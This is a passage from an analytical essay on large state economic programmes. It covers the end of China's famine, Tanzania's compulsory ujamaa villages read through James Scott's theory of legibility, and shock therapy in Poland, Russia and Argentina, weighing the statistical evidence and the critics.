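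A few writers reject even the lower estimates. A book by Yang Songlin concludes that "a much smaller number of deaths can be verified", according to its listing at the German bookseller Hugendubel. However, officials worked to conceal the famine, so the number of verifiable deaths is a poor measure of how many people died.

### The retreat

The government began to respond in the summer of 1960, but large-scale relief came only in 1961. After learning about Xinyang, Mao asked security guards to visit their home villages and report what they saw, apparently because he could no longer trust ordinary reports. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in Hunan in early 1961 and came back convinced that the famine was widespread.

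The state then lowered its grain procurement, closed the communal kitchens and sent millions of workers back to the farms. Peasants could again grow their own food on small plots. Grain imports rose from almost nothing to 5.8 million tons in 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that famine deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961, although villages kept less grain per person on average in 1961 than in any of the three previous years. Relief evidently worked once the government tried it, but by the same estimate, 87 per cent of the famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 had occurred by the end of 1960.

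Grain output did not pass its 1957 level until 1966. From 1978 the party let families farm their own plots again and tested many reforms in a few places before extending them nationwide. It cleared Peng Dehuai's name in December 1978, four years after his death.

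## Compulsory villages in Tanzania and the theory of high modernism

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted collective farming without the force that Stalin and Mao had used to create it. He called his policy ujamaa, Swahili for "familyhood". In *Socialism and rural development* (1967), Nyerere argued that African families had traditionally lived and worked together this way without thinking of it as politics, and that villages could now do the same on a larger scale. He wrote that such a village could succeed only if its members were willing, so the government should explain and encourage but not compel. The Arusha Declaration, his party's statement of aims from the same year, promised "a gradually increasing basic level of material welfare" (reprinted in *Julius Nyerere, lifelong learning and education*).

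The case for villages was largely about distance. Tanzania had about 12 million people in nearly a million square kilometres, and about 95 per cent of them lived in the countryside, mostly in scattered hamlets. If 2,500 families live in hamlets of ten, giving each hamlet a well takes 250 wells, and no hamlet has enough children for a school. If the same families live in ten villages, each village can share a few wells, a school and a clinic. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the plan, in which villagers would farm together with modern methods and the surplus would pay for the services.

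This reasoning leaves out the walk to the fields. A farmer who is moved five kilometres from the family's land spends about two hours a day walking there and back, and can't easily guard the crop from wild pigs at night.

### From persuasion to an order

At first the government tried to attract people to villages with schools, clinics and clean water. By 1973 about two million people, roughly one Tanzanian in seven, had joined ujamaa villages, and most of them still grew their food mainly on family plots. On 6 November 1973, the date given in *Ujamaa Policy*, Nyerere announced that living in villages was now an order. He complained that the government had abolished taxes and built clinics for peasants who had done almost nothing in return. The party set 1976 as the deadline.

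Carlitz and colleagues date compulsion from the end of 1969, by which time a presidential circular had named the same target year. Both dates are defensible, because officials in a few regions were pressing people to move, as in Dodoma in 1971, before the order covered the whole country.

*Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment* (Makamu and Kazianga, 2017) describes how officials burned houses, ripped off roofs and damaged families' belongings while loading them onto trucks. Most people moved no more than about eight kilometres, and few resisted violently.

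At the beginning of 1977 about 13 million people lived in registered villages, but many of them had not moved. Makamu and Kazianga say that officials resettled around 11 million in two years. That figure is roughly the difference between the 13 million and the two million who had joined earlier, so it probably includes people who stayed where they were while officials registered their village. James Scott, who gave high modernism its name, put the number who moved at five million or more in *Seeing Like a State* (1998).

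District officials had a deadline but no guidelines for meeting it. According to Scott, they knew their superiors would judge them by the number of people they moved and villages they created. They put many villages beside main roads, which was convenient for trucks and visiting inspectors. About 60 per cent of the new villages were on semi-arid land that could not support permanent farming.

Scott thinks the haste was meant to "rip the peasantry from their traditional surroundings and networks" (quoted by Carlitz and colleagues). People who have months to prepare can organise against a move. They can also inspect the soil and plant a crop before they leave their old homes. The operation gave many people no time to do any of this.

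### Harvests and food imports

Farmers' maize sales to the state fell from more than 100,000 tons in 1972–73 to about 24,000 in 1974–75, when Tanzania imported roughly 300,000 tons. Nyerere said the money spent on imported food would have bought a cow for every family in the country.

*Ujamaa Policy* attributes the economic crisis of those years to the international recession, higher oil prices and the drought of 1974. Drought is a strong rival explanation for the poor harvests. Maize sales had already fallen to about 74,000 tons in 1973–74, before most of the moves, and they passed 200,000 tons in 1977–78, when most rural people still lived in registered villages. Higher oil prices are a weaker explanation. They used up foreign currency that Tanzania needed for imports, but most farmers used hoes and relied on rain, so they needed little fuel to grow maize.

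Sales to the state are also an imperfect measure of the harvest, because farmers who disliked the official price could eat their maize or sell it privately. Comparing districts doesn't clearly separate the effects of villagisation from those of drought, because officials used drought relief to draw people into villages, so villagisation tended to go further where the rain had failed. The drought probably caused much of the drop, and the moves probably made it worse in 1974–75, when many families were building houses and clearing new fields instead of tending old ones.

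The failure of communal farming is easier to establish. According to Makamu and Kazianga's figures, about 90 per cent of peasants had moved to the new settlements by 1979, but communal plots supplied only 5 per cent of the country's farm output. Drought can't explain the low share, because communal and family plots got the same rain. Villagers evidently put their effort into land whose crops they could keep.

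The surplus that was supposed to pay for schools and clinics never appeared, and Tanzania came to depend heavily on foreign aid. In 1982 the government repealed the law behind the ujamaa villages. By then a war with Uganda and rising interest payments on Tanzania's debts had added to the damage.

### What people got from the villages

Nyerere's government did better on schools. The number of primary pupils rose from about 825,000 in 1967 to 1.5 million in 1975, and enrolment was almost 90 per cent in the 1978 census. By official figures, adult literacy rose from about a third in 1967 to nearly three quarters in 1977. Its water programme was a partial success. In 1971 the government promised a clean supply within 400 metres of every rural household by 1991, but fewer than half had it by then, and many of the pumps no longer worked.

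Villages made it cheaper to reach people, but Kenya increased school enrolment without compulsory resettlement. It abolished fees for the early years of primary school in 1974, and enrolment rose by about half within a year.

In a 2012 doctoral thesis, which Carlitz and colleagues summarise, the economist Philip Osafo-Kwaako looked for lasting effects by comparing age groups exposed to different parts of the programme with older people. Living in a formerly villagised area was associated with more schooling and better public services, largely as Nyerere had promised, but also with lower consumption, despite the gains he had promised from farming.

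Osafo-Kwaako later worked with Carlitz and colleagues on a study of national identity. They used opinion surveys from 2005 and 2008, answered by 849 people in 52 districts. People born between 1960 and 1971 were young enough to have taken the government's new political education classes, which began in the fourth year of primary school, while those born between 1948 and 1959 were too old. The study measured the gap between the two groups' answers in each district, then checked whether it was larger where more of the rural population had lived in registered villages. Permanent differences between districts affect both age groups, so they drop out of the comparison.

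Where the share of people living in villages was 8 percentage points higher, the younger group was about 5 points closer to "only Tanzanian" on a 100-point scale between ethnic and national identity. In those places, men in the younger group were also 6 percentage points more likely to have married outside their ethnic group. Accounting for the droughts of the mid-1970s reduces the effect on identity by about a third. The effect appeared only among people who had attended primary school while the policy was in force, which suggests that the lessons mattered more than the move to villages.

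The programme did not make people trust other ethnic groups more, but it made the younger group more willing to accept one-party rule and less inclined to hold the government to account. These results can't show what Tanzania would have been like without villagisation, because in the average district 95 per cent of rural people were in registered villages, and no district had less than 52 per cent.

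Makamu and Kazianga compared farming and land rights in villages created by the operation and in others nearby, using surveys from 2008 to 2012. Yields were about the same. Although the operation was intended to replace private farming, landowners in its villages were 10 percentage points more likely to be able to sell their land or borrow against it, and women's land rights were almost 4 points higher. Clan heads had controlled the land under customary law, but officials gave each resettled household its own plot with a written record.

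The villages were not chosen at random, so other differences between them may partly explain the results. Equal yields more than thirty years later also don't measure how much food people lost while moving.

### Scott on legibility and local knowledge

Scott compared Tanzania's compulsory villages with other ambitious plans, including Soviet collective farms and the city of Brasília, and tried to explain why schemes meant to improve people's lives had harmed them. He started with legibility, or how easily a state can count, map and tax what it governs. Officials struggle to tax an unmapped hamlet or send its children to school.

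Simplifying something to make it legible can destroy part of what made it work. Scott's opening example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters cleared away undergrowth and dead wood and replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, because they could then count the trunks and predict the timber yield. The first crop grew very well, but the second was often much poorer, since the litter and variety they had removed had been feeding the soil. Because a tree takes about eighty years to mature, the mistake stayed hidden for most of a century.

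The knowledge planners overlook is often what Scott calls metis, his Greek term for practical skill learned through years of work in one place. A Tanzanian farmer might know which hollow stays damp in a dry year and keep several scattered plots so that one failure doesn't ruin the family. This knowledge is hard to write down, and much of it is useless after a forced move to different soil.

Makamu and Kazianga describe a standard plan for the new villages, with two acres for each household's home and garden, arranged around a fifty-acre area for the school, clinic and water supply. Farm blocks surrounded the houses, and officials assigned one crop to each block. An inspector could check a block at a glance, but a pest that attacked its crop would threaten every family that depended on it.

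The political theorist Jacob Levy (2010) adds that Scott's planners reshape society until they can understand it, and often learn much of what they need for administration, so they are not simply ignorant. The Tanzanian government did learn where people lived and could get children into classrooms. But it had not learned how to grow more maize, and knowing where people lived did not help with that.

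### Do Scott's four conditions fit Tanzania?

Scott argued that the worst disasters of state planning combine four conditions: the administrative ordering of nature and society, a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. He didn't claim that every attempt to make society legible ends badly.

Tanzania clearly had administrative ordering. A 1975 law required villages of at least 250 households to register, and the government divided villages into cells of ten houses each.

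High-modernist ideology fits the Tanzanian case less neatly. Nyerere said in 1962 that Tanzanians would get neither tractors nor hospitals unless they lived in proper villages, and his officials assumed that block farming was better than scattered plots. But Nyerere also presented ujamaa as a return to the customs of the African family, which shows little faith in scientific design. Scott's argument is stronger for what officials did than for what Nyerere wrote. Officials often followed the example of British colonial planners, who had also tried to move Africans into orderly settlements.

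Tanzania was an authoritarian state with only one legal party, and officials could burn a house to make its owner leave, but it was far less violent than the Soviet Union or China. People slipped back to their old fields or sold crops on the black market, and the government imported food during the shortage instead of seizing grain from hungry villages. Scott argues that villagisation did less harm than it might have partly because the state was weak and unwilling to use Stalin's methods.

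The government was partly responsible for the weakness of civil society. In the southern region of Ruvuma, a group of villages had farmed communally by choice since the early 1960s. Members ran their own association, which Nyerere had admired, but in 1969 the party dissolved it and took over its assets. The 1975 law abolished the farmers' local cooperatives. When officials began choosing sites beside the roads, farmers had few independent organisations left that could object.

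The Ruvuma villages are the closest thing to a slower version of the same policy. They undermine the claim that communal farming needed compulsion to work at all. But they had only a few hundred unusually committed families, so they don't prove that voluntary villages would have spread across the country.

### Small steps, and what officials measured

Scott ended the book with four pieces of advice for planners. They should take small steps and watch the results before going further, which is close to Popper's piecemeal engineering. They should also prefer steps they can reverse, leave a margin for surprises, and assume that the people affected will later find ways to improve the plan.

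The Tanzanian government could have started by building a school and a well where several hamlets met, then seeing who moved closer. If the well had run dry, families would still have had their old houses. The government could have kept spare land around each village in case the first fields proved poor. It could also have let families choose their own crops, which would have put their knowledge to use.

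Introducing a policy in small steps helps only if someone measures the right result. The government had tried mass resettlement in Dodoma and other regions before the national order of 1973. If it had treated those operations as trials and waited for several harvests, it might have learned how farming suffered. Instead, officials counted the people in the new villages, and by that measure resettlement was working.

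Caution can also do harm. A girl who was eight in 1974 could not wait twenty years for a school, and Scott's rules provide no way to weigh her loss against the risk of a bad harvest. The rules are most persuasive when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as when officials demolish a family's house. Building a school is much less risky, and a government can do it quickly without moving anyone.

### Objections and Scott's replies

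Scott chose cases that had gone wrong, so his book can't show how often the same conditions lead to success. South Korea's land reform is an awkward case for him because it was a large programme run from above by a state that was hardly democratic, and farm output rose. Makamu and Kazianga cite research on how the government bought land from the ruling class and let tenants pay for it in kind. One difference from Tanzania is that tenants could go on farming fields they already knew. The reform changed who owned the land and left the farming to them, which suggests that the loss of local knowledge matters more than a programme's size or speed.

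Public health is an even harder case for people who distrust planners in general. The campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s relied on lists, house-to-house searches and targets, and in parts of South Asia health workers vaccinated people by force. Governments have used similar powers to build sewers and clean up water supplies. But a vaccine works in much the same way in any village, so local knowledge matters less to the treatment itself. Health workers also measured their progress directly, by counting smallpox cases. When they saw that tracing outbreaks worked better than trying to vaccinate everyone, they changed their method.

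In Burkina Faso, a health campaign led families to resettle voluntarily. Teams sprayed rivers to kill the blackflies that spread river blindness, and families then moved to the fertile land nearby, as Makamu and Kazianga recount.

Scott had accepted part of this objection in the book, noting that the records a state needs to provide welfare can also help it round up a minority. In replies to critics published by Cato Unbound (2010), he called legibility a capacity that is neither good nor bad in itself. His example was the French Revolution, which replaced the medieval estates with equal citizenship. This freed people from inherited rank but also let Napoleon conscript them.

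He also denied that he was defending local custom in general, since it often includes oppression. Under villagisation, every adult could join the village assembly regardless of sex. The historian Husseina Dinani found in *Engendering Villagization* (2016) that rural women in Lindi district strategically used the compulsory moves. A husband or clan elder and a young wife might therefore have judged the loss of the old order differently, and Scott's theory offers little basis for deciding which of them was right.

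A different criticism came from economists sympathetic to markets. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, placed the book at the end of a long campaign by the Austrian school of economics against central planning. Friedrich Hayek, the school's best-known member, had argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, whereas market prices let those people coordinate without anyone gathering it. But large firms and markets also simplify. A grain trader, for example, wants a standard bushel of wheat and doesn't need to know the history of the field it came from.

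Scott conceded in Cato Unbound that markets standardise things and lose knowledge in the process, and that the gains in wealth and freedom may still be massive. He cared about how much coercion the process involves, which he treated as a matter of degree. He put the Dutch colonisers of Java at the coercive end. They sorted people of mixed and shifting customs into an official "Chinese" category with its own courts and headmen, and after about sixty years the people in it had come to regard themselves as Chinese. He put language at the other end, because speakers standardise it among themselves and grammarians can rarely stop them from changing it. He put large companies closer to the coercive end than his critics did, because such companies can use their wealth to influence laws and buy up competitors.

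That answer deals well with freedom but only partly with mistakes. A company can misjudge its customers as badly as a ministry misjudges farmers, but if customers can go elsewhere, the company loses money and has a reason to change course. A Tanzanian family on bad soil in 1975 could complain to a district official, but that official's record looked better if the family stayed.

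## Shock therapy in Poland, Russia and Argentina

By the autumn of 1989, Poland's Communists had lost control of the government, and the planned economy was close to breakdown. Shops were short of basic goods, and prices rose by 55 per cent in October alone. The new prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki of the Solidarity movement, wanted markets to replace central planning. Most of the region's other post-Communist governments wanted the same, but they disagreed about the pace. Hungary introduced its reforms in stages. Poland's finance minister, the economist Leszek Balcerowicz, prepared a programme in under four months and introduced most of it on 1 January 1990.

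### What the Polish package contained

Under planning, officials set the price of sausage below what people were willing to pay, so the shops ran out and customers queued. The government now let most prices rise until the queues disappeared. Berg and Blanchard (1994), in *Stabilization and Transition*, report that it cut the share of prices it controlled from 50 per cent to 10, and sharply raised most of those it still controlled. Coal cost households up to seven times as much overnight, according to *Polish Hyperinflation And Stabilization 1989-1990* (1991) by Grzegorz Kolodko, one of the programme's leading critics.

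Freeing prices alone would have turned shortages into more inflation, because the state was running a deficit and the banks were lending freely. So the government planned to balance the budget, mainly by cutting subsidies from about 36 per cent of its spending to 14. The central bank charged other banks 36 per cent interest for the month of January.

Wages were harder to control, because state firms had no private owner with a reason to refuse pay rises. The government therefore taxed firms whose wage bills rose by more than a set limit. In January the limit was 30 per cent of the rate of inflation, and the tax ranged from 200 to 500 per cent of the excess. If prices rose by 45 per cent that month, as the government forecast, pay could rise by 13.5 per cent untaxed and would buy 22 per cent less than before. Prices in fact rose by nearly 80 per cent. Because pay could make up only part of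 any price rise, the higher inflation automatically deepened the cut in purchasing power to 31 per cent, even at firms that paid the untaxed maximum.

The government also let firms exchange zlotys for foreign currency to pay for imports. It fixed the zloty at such a low rate that the average industrial wage was worth 40 cents an hour. It cut tariffs to an average of 10 per cent so that competition from foreign goods would stop state monopolies from charging whatever they liked. Western governments lent a billion dollars to defend the exchange rate.

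Privatisation was the slow part. Poland quickly leased out its shops, but by the end of 1991 it had sold only 26 large firms.

### The case for doing it at once

Supporters of shock therapy argued that these measures depended on one another. If a government frees prices but keeps covering its firms' losses, the firms have little reason to make what customers want. If it cuts subsidies but leaves prices fixed, firms that could have survived will close. On this view, a country that introduces one measure a year spends several years with a combination that doesn't work.

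Balcerowicz also made a political argument, that after a regime falls people briefly accept sacrifices they would normally refuse. He called this a period of "extraordinary politics". Kolodko agreed that the government had immense support but thought the "now-or-never" choice was false. The support didn't last, and when Mazowiecki ran for president in November 1990 he got 18 per cent of the vote.

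In *Winners Take All* (1998), the political scientist Joel Hellman found a different danger in going slowly: the people who had gained most from the early stages of reform blocked further change. Most economists had assumed that reforms would hurt before they helped, and that the people they hurt would vote to stop them. Hellman pointed out that this had hardly happened. Voters in Poland, Hungary and several other countries threw out reforming governments, but the new governments kept nearly all the reforms.

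Partial reform made some people rich by leaving two prices for the same thing. Suppose the state lets oil companies export but fixes the domestic price at $1 a barrel when the world price is $18. Anyone who can buy at home and sell abroad makes $17 a barrel before other costs, so they have every reason to oppose freeing domestic prices even though they welcome free trade. Hellman's other examples include bankers who profited from high inflation and local officials who kept competitors out of their regions.

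Hellman sorted the post-communist countries by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business, and compared their results:

| Extent of reform | Output in 1994, as a percentage of 1989 | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% |
| Slow | 72 | 30% |

The intermediate reformers had the deepest slumps and the fastest growth in inequality, as Hellman's theory predicts. But Hellman says the figures can't establish a cause, and they measure how far a country had gone more than how fast. Hungary is in the advanced group, although its government had rejected the radical approach and benefited from reforms the Communists had begun. The advanced reformers were also all in central Europe, close to Western markets. The slow reformers lost less output than either intermediate group,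 so a government that can't complete its reforms may do worse by starting quickly than by waiting.

### Poland's forecasts and results

Kolodko and Rutkowski (1991), in *The Problem of Transition from a Socialist to a Free Market Economy*, set the Polish government's assumptions for 1990 beside the outcome. The table uses their figures except for prices and national output, where their early numbers make the programme look worse than it was:

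| | Forecast for 1990 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National output | −3% | −12% (official) |
| Industrial production | −5% | −25% |
| Unemployment at the end of the year | 2% | 6.3% |
| Prices, December 1989 to December 1990 | +60% | about +240% |
| Real earnings | −20% | −30% |
| Trade balance | −$0.8 billion | +$2.2 billion |

Kolodko and Rutkowski put inflation at 580 per cent, but that figure compares average prices in 1990 with those in 1989, so it includes the hyperinflation before the programme began. Compounding Berg and Blanchard's monthly rates gives about 240 per cent for the programme's first twelve months, which is four times the forecast. The programme's original forecast was for monthly inflation to fall to about 1 per cent by the middle of 1990, according to EBSCO. Instead, it stayed near 5 per cent for the rest of the year.

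The fall in output is uncertain too. Berg and Blanchard cite a rival estimate of about 5 per cent, which Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who had advised the Polish government, helped produce. Official statisticians could more easily count what state factories had stopped making than what thousands of new traders were selling. Real earnings are also hard to compare, since in 1989 people had money for goods that weren't on the shelves. But Sachs made the change in earnings look too favourable by citing a rise in the average industrial wage from $108 a month to $131. Kolodko and Rutkowski called this "an utter misrepresentation", because most of what Poles bought was priced in zlotys.

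Popper's warning about changing everything at once applies here, since the government introduced at least five large measures on the same day. Berg and Blanchard could still trace the slump to customers who had stopped buying rather than to supplies disrupted by the sudden change. Disrupted supplies would have left firms short of materials, and firms would have raised prices faster than their costs rose. Instead, the share of firms that blamed shortages of supplies or workers for limiting their output fell from 62 per cent in October 1989 to 10 per cent in April 1990, and profit margins shrank. The finding supports Kolodko's complaint that the squeeze on wages and credit was harsher than it needed to be. It doesn't show that the government should have freed prices more slowly, because it could have freed them on the same day with a milder squeeze.

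In early 1991 the Soviet bloc's trading system collapsed, and the volume of Poland's trade with the bloc's former members fell by about 40 per cent, a loss that a slower reform programme would not have prevented. National output dropped by a further 8 to 10 per cent, according to estimates at the time, and unemployment passed 11 per cent.

Poland's economy began growing again in 1992. By 1996 output had passed its 1989 level, and only the Czech Republic recovered as quickly, according to FOR, a think tank that Balcerowicz founded. Kolodko was finance minister for much of that recovery, from 1994 to 1997, so both sides can claim some credit for it. In the early 1990s Poland's output per head, adjusted for prices, was a third of Japan's, and the two are now similar, according to Money.pl's *Polska dogoniła Japonię i dogania Wielką Brytanię. W Londynie chwalą nasz sukces* (2026).

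Shock therapy alone does not explain Poland's 35 years of growth. In 1991 Western governments forgave about half of what Poland owed them, and i24NEWS's *Miracle on the Vistula 2.0* (2026) credits membership of the European Union, which Poland joined in 2004, alongside the market reforms. Slovenia reformed gradually and is still richer than Poland, though it also started richer. Bulgaria, which put off much of its reform, had a banking collapse and hyperinflation in 1996–97. Poland's programme missed nearly all its short-term targets, but the country did become a prosperous market economy, as the programme had promised.

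### Russia: "about six months" of pain

On 28 October 1991 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, asked parliament for power to free prices and carry out other drastic reforms, and he gave an unusually clear timetable for their benefits. He said everyone would suffer for about six months, and then prices would begin to fall. By the autumn of 1992, he said, the economy would stabilise and people's lives would gradually improve (*Once More, Yeltsin Puts Himself in Line of Fire*, *Los Angeles Times*, 1991).

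A month later Yeltsin told local officials that experts expected prices to rise by 200 to 400 per cent, and that their estimate might be too low. He said a government would normally put shops and factories on a commercial footing before freeing prices, but Russia had no time (Interfax, *Yeltsin on problems of economic reform*, 1991).

The Russian government freed most prices on 2 January 1992. They rose by about 245 per cent that month and by about 2,500 per cent over the year, which wiped out most people's savings. In October 1992, when improvement was due, inflation was running at 1,000 per cent a year or more and industrial output had fallen by 17.6 per cent since the reforms began. The Independent reported that a third of Russians earned about 2,000 roubles a month, worth a little over three pounds. *Yeltsin pledges to ease reforms* (Higgins, 1992) describes how Yeltsin went before parliament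 and scolded the government's free-market advisers.

Russia's output fell in every year but one until 1998, when the government defaulted on its debts. By then it was about 40 per cent lower than in 1991, while Poland's had grown by about 40 per cent. The Russian figure probably overstates the loss, because Soviet statistics had counted goods nobody wanted and firms later hid part of their output from the tax authorities. Such measurement problems can't explain the rise in deaths. Male life expectancy fell from about 63.5 years in 1991 to 57.5 in 1994, and didn't regain its 1991 level for nearly twenty years.

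### Why so many Russian men died

In 2009 the sociologists David Stuckler and Lawrence King and the public health researcher Martin McKee blamed much of the rise in deaths on mass privatisation. They defined this as moving at least a quarter of large state firms into private hands within two years by giving away vouchers or shares. They followed death rates among working-age men in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. Mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in those rates, and unemployment was probably a key reason, according to *Countries undergoing economic change urged to limit social and health costs*, a statement from McKee's university, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

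Male death rates rose by 42 per cent between 1991 and 1994 in the five worst-hit countries, all former Soviet republics, and fell by 10 per cent in the five that did best, according to a news report reproduced in KHPG's *Privatisation raised death rate*. The Czech Republic, one of the five that did best, gave away much of its industry through vouchers. To explain such cases, Stuckler, King and McKee reported that mass privatisation didn't raise mortality where at least 45 per cent of people belonged to a church, union or other organisation.

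Critics often replied that Poland had shock therapy without Russia's deaths, an objection that the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* repeats. That misses the claim, which was about giving away large firms quickly, and Poland hadn't done so. The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach had a better answer. In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they made three changes to the original analysis:

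- They recoded which countries had mass privatisation, and when, because the original coding didn't match the published definition.
- They allowed one or two years for privatisation to affect deaths. A man who loses his job in December is unlikely to die of it that same month.
- They allowed for each country's long-term trend. If deaths had been rising faster in Russia than elsewhere for decades, a comparison without this step could blame privatisation for the difference.

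Any one change greatly weakened the link, and any two removed it. Combining a two-year delay with the trends made privatisation appear to lower mortality. A longer paper, Earle and Gehlbach's *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), also found no sign that privatisation had raised deaths across Russia's regions in the early 1990s, and little evidence that it affected mortality through unemployment. Another group of economists reached a similar conclusion from the original data in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist male mortality?* (2010). In *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?* (2010), Stuckler, King and McKee complained that critics had misrepresented basic mortality data.

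Stuckler, King, McKee and a larger team turned to individual towns because comparing two dozen countries was unlikely to settle the question. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) covers 20 Russian towns that each depended on one company. In ten of them the company had transferred at least 90 per cent of its shares within two years, and in the other ten less than half. The researchers paired the towns by eight characteristics, including income and earlier death rates, then interviewed 13,932 residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Between 1992 and 1998, mortality among working-age men was 13 per cent higher in the rapidly privatised towns.

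This is better evidence than the comparison between countries, but the margin of error runs from 1 to 26 per cent. The true uncertainty may be greater because men in the same town share a hospital and an employer, so 12,086 men from 20 towns provide less independent information than the same number from separate towns would. A similar gap persisted from 1999 to 2006, which could mean lasting harm or a difference between the towns that the pairing missed.

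Even if the 13 per cent is right, it is much smaller than the national rise. Premature deaths among Russian men rose 68 per cent, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. The timing doesn't fit well either. Russia auctioned its firms for vouchers between December 1992 and the middle of 1994, by which time male life expectancy had already fallen steeply.

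Alcohol fits the timing of the deaths better. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cut vodka production, raised prices and closed shops. Deaths among men fell abruptly, then climbed again as the campaign lapsed at the end of the decade. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) tested whether deaths fell most, and later rose most, in the Russian regions where people drank most before the campaign, using records from 1978 to 2000. They concluded that the end of the campaign explained a large share of the mortality crisis. Some heavy drinkers who would have died in 1986 lived a few years longer and died in the early 1990s instead, so the campaign made deaths unusually low in the late 1980s and unusually high in the years that followed.

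That can't be the whole explanation. Male life expectancy in 1994 was about four years lower than in 1984, before the campaign started, and it fell again after the financial crisis of 1998. Alcohol and economic reform are also not separate causes. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2010) showed that vodka became far cheaper relative to incomes after 1990, partly because politicians held its price down while other prices soared. There is weak evidence that rapid privatisation itself killed large numbers of people, but much stronger evidence that the collapse as a whole did, with cheap alcohol as one of the main means.

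### Speed or starting conditions?

Poland had advantages that its finance minister didn't create. Most of its farmland had stayed in private hands under Communism, and half of its prices were already free. Russia had whole towns built around one factory, a large arms industry, and a newly formed state. Other former Soviet republics still used the rouble, and until 1993 their central banks could create rouble credit that pushed up Russian prices.

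Cross-country studies disagree about how much speed helped. Oleh Havrylyshyn, a former deputy finance minister of Ukraine, found in a 2007 study for the free-market Cato Institute that rapid reformers had outperformed gradualists after fifteen years. Vladimir Popov, who later worked on the study of Russian towns, concluded in 2000 that speed did little to explain the depth of the slump. He found that countries did worse if their industry and trade were badly distorted or if their governments could no longer collect taxes or enforce laws.

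The two results are more compatible than they look, because Popov was explaining the fall and Havrylyshyn was mostly describing the recovery. Neither could separate speed from geography very well. Most of the rapid reformers were near western Europe and had a prospect of joining the European Union, which gave their governments a reason to reform and made their people more willing to put up with it. The Baltic states are the best evidence for speed, because they had been part of the Soviet Union, reformed fast and are now richer than Russia. Uzbekistan weakens the case for speed, because it reformed very slowly and had one of the mildest slumps of any former Soviet republic, helped by cotton and gold that it could easily sell abroad.

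### Did Russia ever have shock therapy?

Defenders of shock therapy say that Russia started it and then stopped. They have a good case on monetary policy. In early 1993 the central bank was lending at 100 per cent a year while prices rose by 25 per cent in a single month, according to The Moscow Times' *New reforms designed to stabilize*. At that monthly rate, prices rise more than fourteenfold in a year. A firm that borrowed 100 roubles would owe 200 a year later, but that 200 would have only the buying power that 14 roubles had at the time of the loan. Anyone with access to central bank credit was therefore receiving a large subsidy at the expense of everyone who held roubles. The government also kept the domestic price of oil far below the world price, which made exporters rich in the way Hellman described. By Hellman's figures, the richest fifth of Russians increased their share of national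 income by 20 percentage points in about six years.

Poland stabilised its currency quickly and privatised large firms slowly. Russia did nearly the reverse, giving away its firms quickly but taking until the mid-1990s to bring inflation under control. This was probably the most important difference between the two programmes, and calling both "shock therapy" obscures it.

But advocates recommended speed partly because political support wouldn't last, so they can't defend the policy by treating the loss of that support as an outside accident. Yegor Gaidar, who ran the reforms, lost office in December 1992, within a year of freeing prices. A plan that could work only if a weak government carried out every part of it was a poor plan for Russia in 1992. A slower plan might not have done better, though. Gorbachev's partial reforms gave managers more freedom but kept most prices fixed, and after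 several years they ended in empty shops.

### China's two prices

China is the usual example of a slower path that worked. In *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), the economist Isabella Weber describes how Chinese officials debated freeing prices all at once in the 1980s and mostly chose a dual-track system instead. Under this system, a factory had to deliver a fixed quantity to the state at the planned price and could sell anything beyond that at the market price.

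Suppose a steelworks makes 100 tons and owes the state 80. It sells the other 20 at the market price, along with any extra steel it produces, so it has the same reason to expand as a private firm. Customers who rely on planned steel still get their 80 tons. If output doubles and the quota stays the same, 120 of the 200 tons go to market, and the planned share falls from 80 per cent to 40. Officials could see how one product did before freeing the next. By the mid-1990s, markets set nearly all retail prices.

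The system produced the profits Hellman warned about. Officials and their relatives bought goods at the planned price and resold them at the market price, and anger at this corruption helped bring protesters to Tiananmen Square in 1989. Yet the people who profited didn't stop the reform, which is evidence against treating Hellman's pattern as universal.

China also came close to trying shock therapy. In August 1988 the leadership announced that it would lift most remaining price controls within a few years. People emptied the shops and withdrew their savings, inflation for the year passed 18 per cent, and the government dropped the plan within weeks. To Weber, this shows what China avoided. But it is a single episode in an economy that was already overheating, and people were reacting to the announcement rather than to the reform itself.

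Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued in 1994 that Russia couldn't have copied China. About 70 per cent of Chinese workers were farmers, whom new firms could hire without taking anyone from a state factory. Most Russians already worked for the state and had little reason to leave while it kept paying them. China's Communist Party could also enforce delivery quotas, while the Soviet state was losing that ability by 1990. This is a strong objection to using China as a model for Russia, but it doesn't show that gradual reform can't work at all.

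### Argentina since December 2023

Javier Milei, a free-market economist, campaigned for president of Argentina on promises that included closing the central bank and adopting the dollar. After winning the election, he said ending inflation would take 18 to 24 months. He took office on 10 December 2023, when annual inflation was heading for 211 per cent. In his inaugural speech, he said there was no alternative to shock and no money for anything else. He warned that things would get worse before they got better, and promised to cut the deficit by about 5 per cent of national output at the expense of the state, not private citizens.

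Milei could cite recent history to argue for speed. Mauricio Macri, president from 2015 to 2019, tried to cut the deficit in stages while borrowing abroad. Foreign lenders lost confidence in 2018, the peso collapsed, and Macri left office with inflation above 50 per cent.

Within days, the new government more than halved the official value of the peso against the dollar. It stopped most public works, cut energy and transport subsidies, and let pensions and public salaries fall behind inflation. In 2024 Argentina had its first full-year budget surplus in well over a decade. But Milei didn't do everything at once. The government kept tight controls on buying dollars until April 2025, when it lifted most of them for individuals. It has not closed the central bank or adopted the dollar.

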